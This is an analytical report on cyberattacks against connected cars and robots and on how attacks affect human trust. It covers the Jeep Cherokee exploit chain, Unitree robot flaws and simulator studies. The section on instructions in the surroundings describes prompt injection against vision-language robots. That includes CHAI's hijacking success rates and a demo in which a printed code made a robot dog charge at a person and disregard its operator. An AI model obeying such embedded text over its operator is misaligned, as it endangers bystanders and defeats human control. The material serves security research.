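The best evidence comes from real cars. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits*, collected flaws from eight hacking competitions in China, plus some that researchers submitted separately. The competitions covered 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers and lasted about 15 days each. Teams received a test car and its app but no technical documents, and then had to repeat each attack on another car of the same model that they had no legitimate access to. After testing the reports on real vehicles and removing duplicates, the organisers confirmed 649 exploitable flaws.

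The largest group, 236 flaws, concerned authorisation in a broad sense that includes passwords. In 135 of these, a system gave access to someone it should have refused, and in 75 the password was weak. Only 8 involved a false identity. Outside this group, 5 flaws allowed GPS spoofing and 7 allowed file tampering. Skilled competitors found these flaws in a fortnight, so flaws that take a laboratory and a year to discover are probably underrepresented. But an attacker who wants quick results would presumably look in the same places.

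Wang and colleagues also cite a flaw in Kia's systems, disclosed in September 2024, that let an attacker control a car remotely using only its licence plate number. The attacker could do what the owner's app allowed, such as unlock the doors and start the engine, but could not steer. Unauthorised control can therefore be partial, and someone who can only open a car's doors may still endanger a passenger.

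### The Jeep Cherokee

The best-known case of unauthorised control over a car is from July 2015. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive interfered with a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg, by arrangement, drove it on a highway. Fortune (2015) quotes Greenberg's account of software that could send commands through the entertainment system to the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission.

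Researchers had been injecting messages into cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics replied that an attacker would first need close physical access to the car. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to refute them by attacking an unmodified car remotely. They weren't quite the first to attack a car from a distance, as CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, points to similar work published in 2011.

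The route from the entertainment unit to the driving functions had three stages:

1. **An open service.** The unit was connected to the Sprint mobile network, and one of its services accepted instructions from that network without a password.
2. **An unprotected chip.** The unit's main processor could not send messages to the brakes itself, but a neighbouring chip was connected to the car's internal networks. Miller and Valasek replaced the chip's software, and the car did not check who had written the replacement.
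3. **Trusting controllers.** The altered chip sent messages to the units that control the brakes, steering and transmission. Those units acted on them because they had no way to verify a message's sender.

The attack began with a missing check, continued with tampering and ended with something close to spoofing. An engineer who asked only whether outsiders could forge a message to the brakes might have answered no, because the brakes had no connection to the outside world.

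Valasek and Miller had less control of the Jeep than later accounts suggest. gHale (2026) writes in *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* that they could take control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. In their own summary, they claim physical control of "some aspects" of the vehicle, and Greenberg reported that they could turn the wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. They could still cut the transmission on a highway, which was dangerous.

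Chrysler at first offered an update that owners could install themselves or get from a dealer. A spokesperson told Autoblog (2015) that the company routinely tested its products for such weaknesses. Its parent, Fiat Chrysler, then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install the fix, and said that measures on the mobile network were already blocking the remote attack. The company said it knew of no injuries from the flaw, and that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, prolonged physical access to a vehicle and a long period of programming.

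That reply was accurate about the effort needed to develop the attack, but attacking a second Jeep would have taken much less. The researchers needed physical access to learn how the car worked, and once they knew, they could reach other cars over the mobile network. An airport that hears a similar reply from its shuttle's manufacturer should ask how much work it would take to attack another vehicle the same way.

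### Where the flaws in cars are now

The route through the entertainment system is still a concern. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over the entertainment unit and then sends forged messages to the brakes or steering. In this scenario, the attacker also needs a flaw in the gateway, the device that connects the car's internal networks.

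Many of the flaws that people report today are outside the car. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 flaws in automotive software. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) explains that they used records from January 2022 to September 2024 in the US National Vulnerability Database and did not test any cars. They checked the records against other sources and sorted them by the software affected, their severity and the stage of development at which the mistake arose.

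External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, which records and transmits data about the car, for 14.8%. The share in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled since the previous decade. As Nordqvist (2026) warns in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*, this is a change in the mix of reported flaws and does not measure a driver's chance of being attacked. The mix also depends on where researchers choose to look.

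Sorting flaws by software and severity does not show how many give access to the brakes or steering. Basu told Öz that not every flaw gives access to driving controls or can be exploited remotely, and that the study cannot establish what share of cars attackers could hack. Only 17 of the flaws appeared in the American government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In the competition data, 46 of the 649 flaws, or 7%, were in driver-assistance systems, gateways and smaller control units. That figure is only a rough guide, because an attacker can enter through one component and move to another, as Miller and Valasek did.

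A flaw outside the car may or may not give an attacker control of it. The Kia flaw let outsiders use the owner's remote commands, but a leak that came to light in December 2024 exposed only data. Data on about 800,000 electric cars from Volkswagen and its sister brands had been accessible on the internet for months. *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* (Delaryd, 2026) reports that it included exact positions and owners' home addresses. Anyone who found the data could have used it to follow a driver's movements, but not to control the car.

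Basu advises manufacturers to isolate the driving systems from everything connected to the outside. Isolation would have blocked the Jeep attack, but it protects less against someone who steals an operator's login, because the shuttle has to accept orders from the control room.

### Robots that obey strangers

In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of four robot models from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within range.

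*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two further flaws, both in the Go2 robot dog. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two more in an edition of the G1 humanoid for researchers and developers.

| Flaw | Affected versions | How a stranger gains control | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27509 | Go2: 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and the EDU edition of 1.1.11 | Sends the robot a program over the local network without logging in | Original attack fails on the ordinary 1.1.11; flaw will probably remain in the EDU edition |
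| CVE-2026-27510 | Go2: 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 | Alters a program stored in the owner's phone app | 1.1.13, February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640 | G1 EDU: up to 1.5.2 | Connects from a nearby network or over Bluetooth without logging in | 1.5.5.0, September 2026, reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack |

One Go2 flaw was a missing login and the other involved tampering, but both let a stranger's program run on the robot. In both demonstrations, the program ran when somebody pressed a button on the robot's handheld controller, so an authorised owner could have triggered the attack without knowing it. A log of button presses would have recorded only an ordinary order from an authorised person.

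The G1 attack also involved a failure of authorisation in Unitree's cloud service, which would give a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account without checking whether that person owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July 2026. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed version of the robot's own software. Version 1.5.5.0 came out four days later, but Laflamme has not tested it.

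Unitree responded better than many manufacturers do. Its staff reproduced the Go2 attacks, opened a public channel for reporting flaws and tightened their review of programs that users share. Laflamme praised their professionalism but thought the company needed more security staff. He earned $6,700 in rewards for the G1 work. A buyer can treat this response as evidence of the manufacturer's conduct, but not of how many flaws remain.

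The Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, had a worse problem. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app, anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without a login. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. People usually rely on someone in charge to step in when a machine misbehaves, and this flaw removes that safeguard. Spain's national cybersecurity agency lists no fix from the manufacturer, Ghost Robotics.

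These robots are not unusual. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference published a database of 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of them (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The database counts disclosed flaws, so popular robots that researchers can afford are probably overrepresented.

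### Instructions in the surroundings

A login protects a machine only if orders have to pass through it, as they do in a conventional shuttle. A stop order arrives over the radio link in a fixed format, while camera images go to software that can only turn them into a list of objects and positions. If someone paints "drive faster" on a wall, the software lists the wall as an object and does not treat the words as an order.

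Some newer robots take instructions in ordinary language, using a model that also interprets camera images. The model receives the operator's request, the image and any writing in the image as one combined input, and produces a plan that seems to fit all of it. It has been trained to follow instructions, which can include those written in the image. Developers also train such models to give the operator's words priority, but this is only a learned tendency, and a well-worded sign can sometimes override it.

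Programmers have dealt with a similar confusion in injection flaws, where a program treats data from a stranger as part of a command. Wang and colleagues found 79 of these flaws. Programmers usually fix them by passing the data separately from the command, so that the program never interprets it as one. Nobody has found an equally dependable remedy for language models, because the robot needs the model to interpret what it sees and hears.

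In *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks succeed. They searched for the most effective wording, then placed the written instructions in scenes that a model had to interpret. The highest success rates were 95.5% for making a drone's tracking system pick the wrong target, 81.8% for making a driving model choose the wrong action and 68.1% for making a drone choose an unsafe landing site. The signs also worked in most trials on a small real vehicle that used GPT-4o. These signs were carefully prepared, so one scribbled by a passer-by would probably do worse. The driving model was a research system, and a commercial car with separate collision-avoidance software might have braked anyway.

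The team BT6 demonstrated similar attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, on a Unitree Go2 robot running two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics model. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that the team spoke near the robot's microphone and showed things to its camera, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or changing the software. In one test, the robot read a printed code containing instructions to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump, and its behaviour then changed noticeably. The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

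BT6 also described cases in which a robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted its operator's later orders because of earlier input. The operator was still logged in and had authority, but no longer had dependable control.

A shuttle cannot ignore all instructions in its surroundings, because some are valid, such as road signs or a construction worker's raised hand. A human driver distinguishes these from an advertisement that says "Turn left now!" by judging who gave the instruction and whether that person has the right to direct traffic. One cautious design would let instructions from the surroundings slow or stop the shuttle but never make it go faster, leave its route or ignore an obstacle. Someone could still strand the passengers with a false instruction, but anyone can already do that by standing in the road.

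### Police officers and owners

Unauthorised control is easy to recognise when the attacker is a stranger, but harder when the machine rejects orders that someone has a right to give, or when someone's permissions let them give orders that they have no right to give.

A police officer who steps in front of the shuttle and raises a hand has the legal authority to stop it, even without a login. If the shuttle drove on because it accepts only authenticated orders, that would be illegal. The officer's authority is also limited, and may cover stopping the shuttle but not access to its passengers' travel records.

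An officer in the road has to be there and can stop only one vehicle, but a thief who stole the key to a remote police command could stop all 10,000 shuttles of the same model. The remote command therefore needs strong authentication, a limit on how many vehicles one order can affect and a record of who used it. The red emergency button inside the shuttle needs none of these. Its designers left out the login on purpose, because a delay in an emergency would do more harm than an occasional prank. Whether a missing check is a vulnerability depends on who can reach the control and what they can do with it.

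Owners who modify their machines are a harder case. Laflamme began his research by installing software from RoboVerse, a community of Unitree users who bypass the manufacturer's restrictions. Unitree had not approved the change, but he and a colleague had paid for the robot. If ownership gives authority, this was neither tampering nor unauthorised control, though the same method would have been both on somebody else's robot. Unitree will probably leave one of the flaws open in the EDU edition of the Go2 because that edition is meant for buyers who want to run their own programs, but the same openness helps a stranger on the same network. It would be better to keep the function and require the owner to log in.

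An owner's authority has limits too. If the airport removed the shuttle's speed cap to shorten queues, it would be changing its own property, but it would make little difference to the traveller crossing the road whether the airport or an intruder had removed the cap. She never agreed to the higher speed, and her reason for trusting the shuttle may have depended on the cap.

### When the authorised controller is the worry

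The manufacturer's remote access is the most difficult case, because every check can work as intended. The shuttle authenticates the manufacturer, the manufacturer has permission to update the software, and the airport agreed to this in the contract. The airport may still worry about what the manufacturer could do with that access, or what a government could force it to do.

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, investigated this worry in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals. One came from the Dutch company VDL and could not receive software updates over the air. The other came from the Chinese company Yutong, which could access it through a mobile connection for updates and diagnostics. That access included the system that manages the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the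 bus or make it unusable, but could not steer it. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever used this ability, and the bus was legally in service as a type that regulators had approved.

Yutong replied that it strictly obeys the laws of the countries where its buses run. It said it uses the vehicles' data only for maintenance and improvement, stores it encrypted in Frankfurt, and lets nobody see it without the customer's permission. This addresses privacy better than control. Ruter was concerned that Yutong could stop a bus, and a promise about data does not remove that ability.

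The US Commerce Department went further in January 2025, when it issued a rule banning the import and sale of passenger vehicles with certain technology from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has legal power over. The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, and the software that drives it automatically. The software ban starts with the 2027 model year and the ban on connection hardware with 2030. City buses like Ruter's are too heavy to fall under the rule.

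The department can ban a car without finding a flaw in it. It argues that China or Russia could compel a supplier to misuse its legitimate access, and that no inspection of today's software can rule this out, because the supplier can send different software tomorrow. Polestar, a Swedish carmaker under Chinese ownership, objected that the proposed rule would effectively ban it from selling cars in the United States, including those it built in South Carolina. A supplier's nationality is a crude measure of risk. It would not have flagged the Jeep, which an American company had sold with a service open to strangers, and it treats a careful Chinese supplier the same as a careless one. But restricting suppliers by nationality does address the misuse of legitimate access, which even a flawless login cannot prevent.

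A gentler option for Ruter is to remove the SIM card. The Yutong bus connects through a single mobile link, so this would cut the manufacturer off. It would also stop over-the-air security updates, so staff would have to install them by hand, as Jeep owners could with the USB sticks Fiat Chrysler sent them. An airport could keep remote updates but require both the manufacturer and the airport to sign each one. The manufacturer could then no longer change the shuttles' software on its own, but the airport would need someone able to judge the updates before signing them.

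## How attacks change people's trust and behaviour

A passenger on the airport shuttle cannot check who signed its last update or whether its satellite signals are genuine, so she judges it by how the ride feels and what other people tell her. For her trust to be calibrated, it has to fall when an attack makes the shuttle untrustworthy and rise again once engineers repair it. Psychologists have tested how well people manage this, mostly by staging attacks on simulated self-driving cars. They find that people often overlook an attack or let the car keep driving anyway, and that people who have clearly experienced one may stay wary after the problem is gone.

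### Rides that go wrong

*Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions* (Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a shuttle ride. Fifty people took turns in the front passenger seat of a full-sized car body, facing a wide screen that showed a copy of Coventry's streets. They used a tablet to start the ride, follow its progress and call for help. Each person took three rides of 10 to 12 minutes, in varying order. One ride was normal. In another, the car left its planned route without explanation, to simulate an intruder's interference. In the remaining ride, the tablet froze and showed a ransomware message demanding money to continue the trip.

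After each ride, the passengers rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average rating | Normal ride | Route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence that personal data are safe | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Sense of risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

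Trust started a little above the midpoint of 3 and fell below it after each attack. Trust after the two attacks differed by 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. Alam and colleagues suggest that once something has damaged people's trust even slightly, a more severe incident does little further damage in the short term. Two attacks are too few to establish this, and these two differed in kind as well as severity. However, people felt less safe and less willing to ride again after the ransomware than after the route change.

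Passengers' confidence in data protection fell by 0.64 points, about as much as their trust did. This is surprising because a change of route does not by itself expose anyone's data. Passengers may have reasoned that a company that cannot keep its car on the right route probably cannot keep its records safe either. They may also have given lower ratings overall because the ride was unpleasant, in which case the questionnaire partly measured annoyance.

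### After the repair

Lim, Prendez and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cybersecurity Attacks on Human Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Operations*, also measured trust after the attacks had stopped. Their 40 participants drove a simulated car three times: normally, then under attack, then without any faults. They trusted the car less after the attacks, and the final drive did not return their trust to its earlier level. Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, describe the recovery as only partial.

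Some participants also received a notice that engineers had mitigated the flaw. The notice did not significantly repair their trust, but with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, of nearly one standard deviation. It would probably have missed a small improvement.

If the repair worked, these drivers trusted the car too little, but their distrust may have been reasonable given the evidence they had. They had the manufacturer's word that the flaw was gone and one drive without trouble, and a trouble-free drive is weak evidence of safety when an attacker can wait. An airport that wants passengers back after an attack may therefore need to give them stronger evidence than an announcement, such as a report from an outside team that tried the same attack and failed. Lim and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

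### What the company does next

A company's conduct after an attack also affects trust. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues studied this in three online experiments, two in the UK and one in Japan. Participants first read a review of a self-driving car, "Vehicle X", with star ratings for ten features such as safety, comfort and running costs. One feature was "cyber", meaning the car's readiness for an attack, and the researchers randomly gave it 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5. The other nine ratings were the same for everyone.

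Participants then watched an animated drive from inside the car, which overtook three buses and waited behind two. During the last overtaking manoeuvre, the dashboard flashed and moved strangely and a warning sounded. The researchers explained that this was a cyberattack. Finally, participants read how the company had responded. In the good version, it had followed a recovery plan, isolated the incident, reported it promptly to the authorities, informed its customers and offered compensation. In the bad version, it had done none of this.

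| | UK, first experiment | UK, second experiment | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 163 | 155 | 155 |
| Trust in the car before the drive (0 to 100) | 79.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Trust at the end, all participants | 34.2 | 32.2 | 35.7 |
| Trust at the end, good response | About 44 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| Trust at the end, bad response | About 25 | 26.4 | 27.5 |

Trust fell by more than half in both British experiments and by nearly half in Japan, but the starting scores were unusually high because participants had just read a review of the car. Before reading it, people in the first experiment rated their trust in self-driving cars in general at only 36.6. After the attack, their trust in Vehicle X was close to that level. The attack may have removed the trust the car had gained from the review.

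The company's response clearly affected trust in all three experiments, especially trust in the company itself. In Japan, for example, trust in the company ended at 48.2 after a good response and 27.0 after a bad one. But every participant read one version or the other, so there is no way to tell whether the good response restored trust, the bad one reduced it further, or both. The good response also combined several actions, including isolating the incident, which is relevant to whether the car is now safe, and compensation, which is not. Some of the trust a company regains this way may therefore have little to do with its cars.

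### Does a security rating help?

Before the attack, people trusted the car more if it had a better security rating, according to the paper's abstract. But in the first experiment, the rating did not significantly affect trust in the car at any stage, though it did affect initial trust in the company. The difference seems to come from the word "cyber". Several participants said they had not understood it, and the participants as a group ranked it last of ten features they might want in a car.

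For the second British experiment and the Japanese one, the researchers added a short definition of each feature. "Cyber" rose to fifth place in both countries, and the rating now affected initial trust in the car, with people who read that it had 3.0 or 4.8 stars trusting it more than those who read that it had 0.8. The abstract is therefore accurate for the later experiments but not for the first. The definitions probably caused the change, but the researchers did not test this by giving definitions to a random half of one group, and they also dropped some of the opening questions.

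Even with the definition, the rating did not matter for long. It had no significant effect on trust while the drive was going well. Just after the attack, people who had seen the top rating trusted the car about six points more than the others. By the end, the clearest remaining effect was that British participants who had seen the lowest rating trusted the car less than their Japanese counterparts (20.1 compared with 37.3). Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that British culture puts more weight on institutions managing risks in advance, but this is a guess, because the study had only one sample from each country.

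A good rating also did little to protect the company from blame. In the first experiment, even participants who had read that its car had 4.8 stars for security agreed strongly that the company could have prepared better. Their agreement averaged 77 out of 100 after a good response and 89 after a bad one. In this and the later experiments, participants also blamed the company more for the attack itself if it had responded badly, although the response could not have caused the attack. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for how appropriate each person thought the response was.

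### Attacks that people explain away

In these three experiments, the researchers told all the participants that an attack had happened. People who aren't told often find another explanation. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, surveyed 100 American car owners about two attacks that deceive a car's cameras, one using an altered stop sign and the other a patch on the road that looked like dirt.

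The car owners could see that the altered sign and the dirty road differed from clean ones. They generally expected a self-driving car to have more trouble than a person, but still leaned towards thinking it would cope. They were particularly optimistic about the dirty road, where they thought the car would detect the lane about as well as a human driver.

Each person then watched one of two videos, each about 11 seconds long. In one, the simulated car failed to recognise the altered sign and overshot it. Of the 57 people who saw this, 54 wrote that the car had stopped at the sign and 13 that it had not stopped or that a human had intervened, with some giving both answers. Only three wrote that somebody had tampered with the sign. In the other video, the patch made the car swerve into an oncoming truck. Of the 43 people who saw this, 28 blamed a fault or confusion in the car's AI and 24 mentioned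 the state of the road. Several mistook the patch for ice.

These explanations were sensible, since drivers encounter ice far more often than sabotage, but they have consequences for trust. After watching the crash, people trusted AI in driving less and worried about it more. Those who watched the car overshoot the sign did not become more worried, because their reaction depended on the damage they saw. An attacker who practised on the shuttle without hurting anyone could benefit if people judged that attack by its damage too.

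The method may exaggerate how unobservant people are. The videos were short, the sign was small and seen at an angle, and human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that viewers may not have thought an overshoot worth mentioning. A driver on a real road would have more time to look but would also have other things to watch.

When asked what information would help a driver take over safely, 34 of the 43 people who had seen the crash wanted an alert. An alert would help if the software detected that it could not find the lane, but not against a good forgery, because software that accepts a false position as correct has nothing to trigger a warning.

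### Noticing without acting

People who notice something wrong may still leave the car in control. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested 20 drivers in a simulator at Colorado State University. The car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. Each driver faced four unexpected attacks on separate drives, and afterwards answered a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had noticed.

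| Attack | Drivers who noticed, out of 20 | Drivers who stopped the car, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding light at the windscreen | 19 | 13 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 |
| Misbehaving instrument panel | 19 | 0 |
| Manipulated traffic lights | 19 | 14 |

Drivers noticed the attack on 72 of the 80 drives but stopped the car on only 37. The question they were asked may have overstated how often they noticed, because it showed them the correct answer. Aliebrahimi considers stopping the safest response because an intruder has compromised the car, but a driver whose instruments malfunction while the car stays in its lane could reasonably continue to somewhere safer.

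The drivers' inaction is harder to excuse in the blinding-light attack, because seven of them noticed the light and let the car continue although they could not see the road ahead. Aliebrahimi interprets this as too much trust in the automation, which did not seem to need the drivers' help. But some may not have known what to do, or may have felt little urgency in a simulator where nobody could get hurt.

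Three drivers stopped at the altered sign without noticing the alteration, because they saw that the car was not slowing down. The shuttle's attendant likewise needs to know what the shuttle should be doing and to stop it when it does something else. He doesn't need to work out whether the cause is spoofing, tampering or a worn brake pad.

Knowledge of cybersecurity may help people pay attention, but the evidence is weak. Aliebrahimi compared drivers' awareness of their surroundings with their answers to seven questions about security and connected cars, separately for each of the four drives. Seven of the 28 comparisons were clearly significant, while chance alone would produce one or two. But no question gave a significant result on more than two drives, and all the comparisons used the same 20 people.

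Distraction makes it harder for people to respond to an attack. *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (2025), a Virginia Tech study, looked at cars that need no continuous supervision, which lets people do other things during the ride. Its 45 participants sat in a simulator with no side task, one or two. Those with any side task were less aware of the road around them, and after an attack they took longer to look at the important information and to respond. The delays were especially long for people with two tasks.

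The shuttle's passengers have no steering wheel, so these results matter mainly for the operator in the control room. He monitors several shuttles at once, and each distracts him from the others. A specific task might serve him better than a general duty to stay alert. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) designed such a task for drone operators, who help detect GPS spoofing by working out the drone's real position from what they see. A shuttle operator could do the same by regularly comparing a vehicle's reported position with the buildings in its camera picture, provided the intruder has not also altered the picture.

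### An attack or an ordinary fault

Ordinary faults also lower trust, so the falls in trust after attacks do not by themselves show that people react strongly to malice. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes an experiment by Mishler and Chen in which 122 people experienced driving automation that worked, asked them to take over, or malfunctioned. Trust fell significantly after the requests and the malfunctions, although no attacker was involved. To isolate the effect of malice, researchers would have to compare an attack with an accidental fault that was just as visible and disruptive.

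None of the experiments described here does this. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) comes closest. It reports a simulator study that recruited 38 drivers, of whom 37 finished. The car drove itself along a motorway while they did a word-search puzzle, and they could take over whenever they liked. On one drive, the turn signals failed without any warning as the car overtook. On another, a ransomware message addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to release their personal data. The car drove equally well in both cases.

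Six drivers took over after the turn signals failed and nine after the ransomware, compared with none on a normal drive. The difference between six and nine was not significant, and the experiment was far too small to show whether it was real. An experiment with separate groups would need nearly 400 drivers in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The difference was clearer in how many drivers went back to the puzzle, with 32 doing so after the turn signals failed and 24 after the ransomware.

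The ransomware disturbed people more, but it was also much easier to see. Of the six who took over after the turn signals failed, only one reported noticing the fault. A fairer test would compare the ransomware with an equally prominent error message, such as a notice that the navigation system had crashed and lost the driver's data.

After one event, 81% of drivers let the car continue, and after the other, 73% did. Payre and colleagues think drivers distinguish a car's connected features from its ability to drive. That distinction held in this simulator, but Miller and Valasek reached the brakes of a Jeep through its entertainment unit. A driver of that Jeep who ignored a strange message on the screen could have been making a serious mistake.

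Taking over also carried risks. One driver took control after seeing the ransomware and crashed about four seconds later, although the car had been driving itself well. An attacker who can only display a message may therefore still cause an accident by frightening the driver into taking over.

Experiments on drone crews also came close to comparing attacks with failures. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, people worked with a pilot they believed was automated but who was really an experimenter. The crews faced display failures, strange behaviour by the pilot and a hijacking in which the pilot gave them false information about their destination. The hijacking happened only once, in the final mission, so the researchers concentrated on the two kinds of failure. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*,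 used a similar set-up and found that crews that performed badly trusted the pilot less. The result does not show whether low trust caused the poor performance or followed from it.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested an accidental failure in a simulated self-driving car. Trust fell at once but recovered fully over time, whereas it stayed low after the attacks that Lim and colleagues staged. The difference fits the idea that people find malice harder to forgive than accidents, but the experiments also used different cars, failures and schedules, any of which could explain it. For example, Lim and colleagues' drivers went through several incidents in one drive, which might have kept their trust low even if the incidents had been accidental.

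Malice could plausibly increase or reduce the damage to trust. A passenger might fear an attacker more than a bug because the attacker could return and choose a worse moment. She might also be more forgiving, since a company attacked by criminals is partly a victim, while a company that wrote bad software is solely to blame. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues' animation could help to settle this with little effort. Researchers could show all participants the same flashing dashboard, then tell a random half that a hacker had caused it and the other half that a software bug had.

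### How far the experiments can be trusted

Simulators are particularly limited for studying attacks because participants know they can't be hurt, so their ratings are partly predictions of how they would feel on a real road. Those predictions might be wrong in either direction, because a real attack would be more frightening, but a real passenger would also have a reason to stay in the vehicle, such as a flight to catch.

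People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Payre and colleagues found no significant difference in trust ratings between the normal drive and the two failures, even though some drivers had taken over and others had abandoned their puzzles. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (2022), a related paper on 38 drivers who experienced the same two kinds of failure, found that trust did fall, especially after the ransomware. Records of what people did are a safer guide when the choice of questionnaire or analysis can change the result.

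The participants were not typical passengers either. In Alam and colleagues' study, 62% were between 21 and 30, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate. Nearly all the experiments concerned cars, so their results may not apply to a patient with an insulin pump, who cannot easily get insulin another way, or to a worker who shares a warehouse with robots every day.

Professionals may also react differently from the public. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) put pilots in a flight simulator, attacked their instruments, and examined how each attack changed their trust in the affected system and whether they would trust it again later in the flight. These questions are more useful in a control room than whether people trust automation in general, because an operator who has caught one false position report has to decide whether to ignore the satellite receiver, stop that shuttle or stop them all.

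### Fear of hacking and willingness to ride

People who worry about hacking tend to trust self-driving cars less. King and Halawi (2023) found this in a survey of 209 licensed American drivers, reported in *A Quantitative Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity as a Component of Trust*. They interpret it as fear reducing trust, but a survey taken at one time cannot rule out that people who already distrust the cars are more willing to believe hackers can get into them.

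The fear does not seem to come only from ignorance. Khan and colleagues surveyed 2,062 people in Australia, New Zealand, the UK and the United States in 2023. According to Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, people with more education saw cybersecurity as less of a barrier to self-driving cars, but people who knew more about the cars and about cybersecurity saw it as a bigger barrier. This may be because education makes people comfortable with technology in general, while people who know about these cars and their security are more aware of what can go wrong.

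Many people probably do not think about hacking until it happens. One British participant said their opinion of the company changed from "competent" to "negligent" as soon as the attack occurred. A survey that asks directly about cyberattacks may therefore overstate how much passengers worry about them on an ordinary day, and understate how quickly that worry could change.

*One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Australian university UNSW, states that most people tested in the UK and Japan, and in early Australian research, would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. It cites work by the Cardiff team behind the Vehicle X experiments.

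The published results are much milder. In the first British experiment, participants rated their willingness to use any self-driving car at 49.8 out of 100 beforehand and 42.6 afterwards, where zero meant that they would not use one. The mean and standard deviation reported for the later ratings are possible only if at most 37% of participants chose zero, so more than half could not have done so. Trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 36.6 to 41.1. The published experiment does not support UNSW's claim, though UNSW may be relying on unpublished data, since the paper it cites was still under review.

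Participants thus lost much of their trust in the car they had seen attacked but did not turn against self-driving cars as a whole. A manufacturer's response to an attack may still affect its competitors. In all three experiments, people who read about a bad response were less willing to use any self-driving car than those who read about a good one. An airport with a well-protected self-driving shuttle could lose passengers because another manufacturer handled an attack badly.

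Participants gave all these answers within minutes of an animated drive in which nobody was hurt. A real hijacking with injuries might keep people from riding for years, or they might return within weeks because the bus takes twice as long. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same passengers for months after a real attack.

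## Security assurance: building a case for trust

Most passengers will never examine the shuttle's security, so they rely on people such as the airport's safety manager, who decides whether the shuttle may carry them. To decide well, she needs security assurance from the manufacturer, meaning reasons, backed by evidence, to be confident that the shuttle resists stated threats.

Security is a property of the shuttle, while assurance depends on what people can show about that security. A secure shuttle offers little assurance if the manufacturer has lost the test records.

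Compliance means following the rules of a standard or contract. A standard might require the manufacturer to sign its software updates, and an auditor can check that it does. Compliance is useful evidence, but SolarWinds signed its updates, including those that intruders had altered. Netkachova and Bloomfield treat compliance as one of three ways to justify a system. The other two are supporting specific claims about the system's behaviour and showing that its potential vulnerabilities do no harm, and engineers can combine all three.

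Reassurance is meant to make people feel safer, and it can do so even if the shuttle is dangerous. One way to tell reassurance from assurance is to ask whether the manufacturer could have offered the same thing if the shuttle were insecure. Any manufacturer can announce that security is its top priority, but an insecure shuttle is unlikely to get a good report from skilled attackers who test it.

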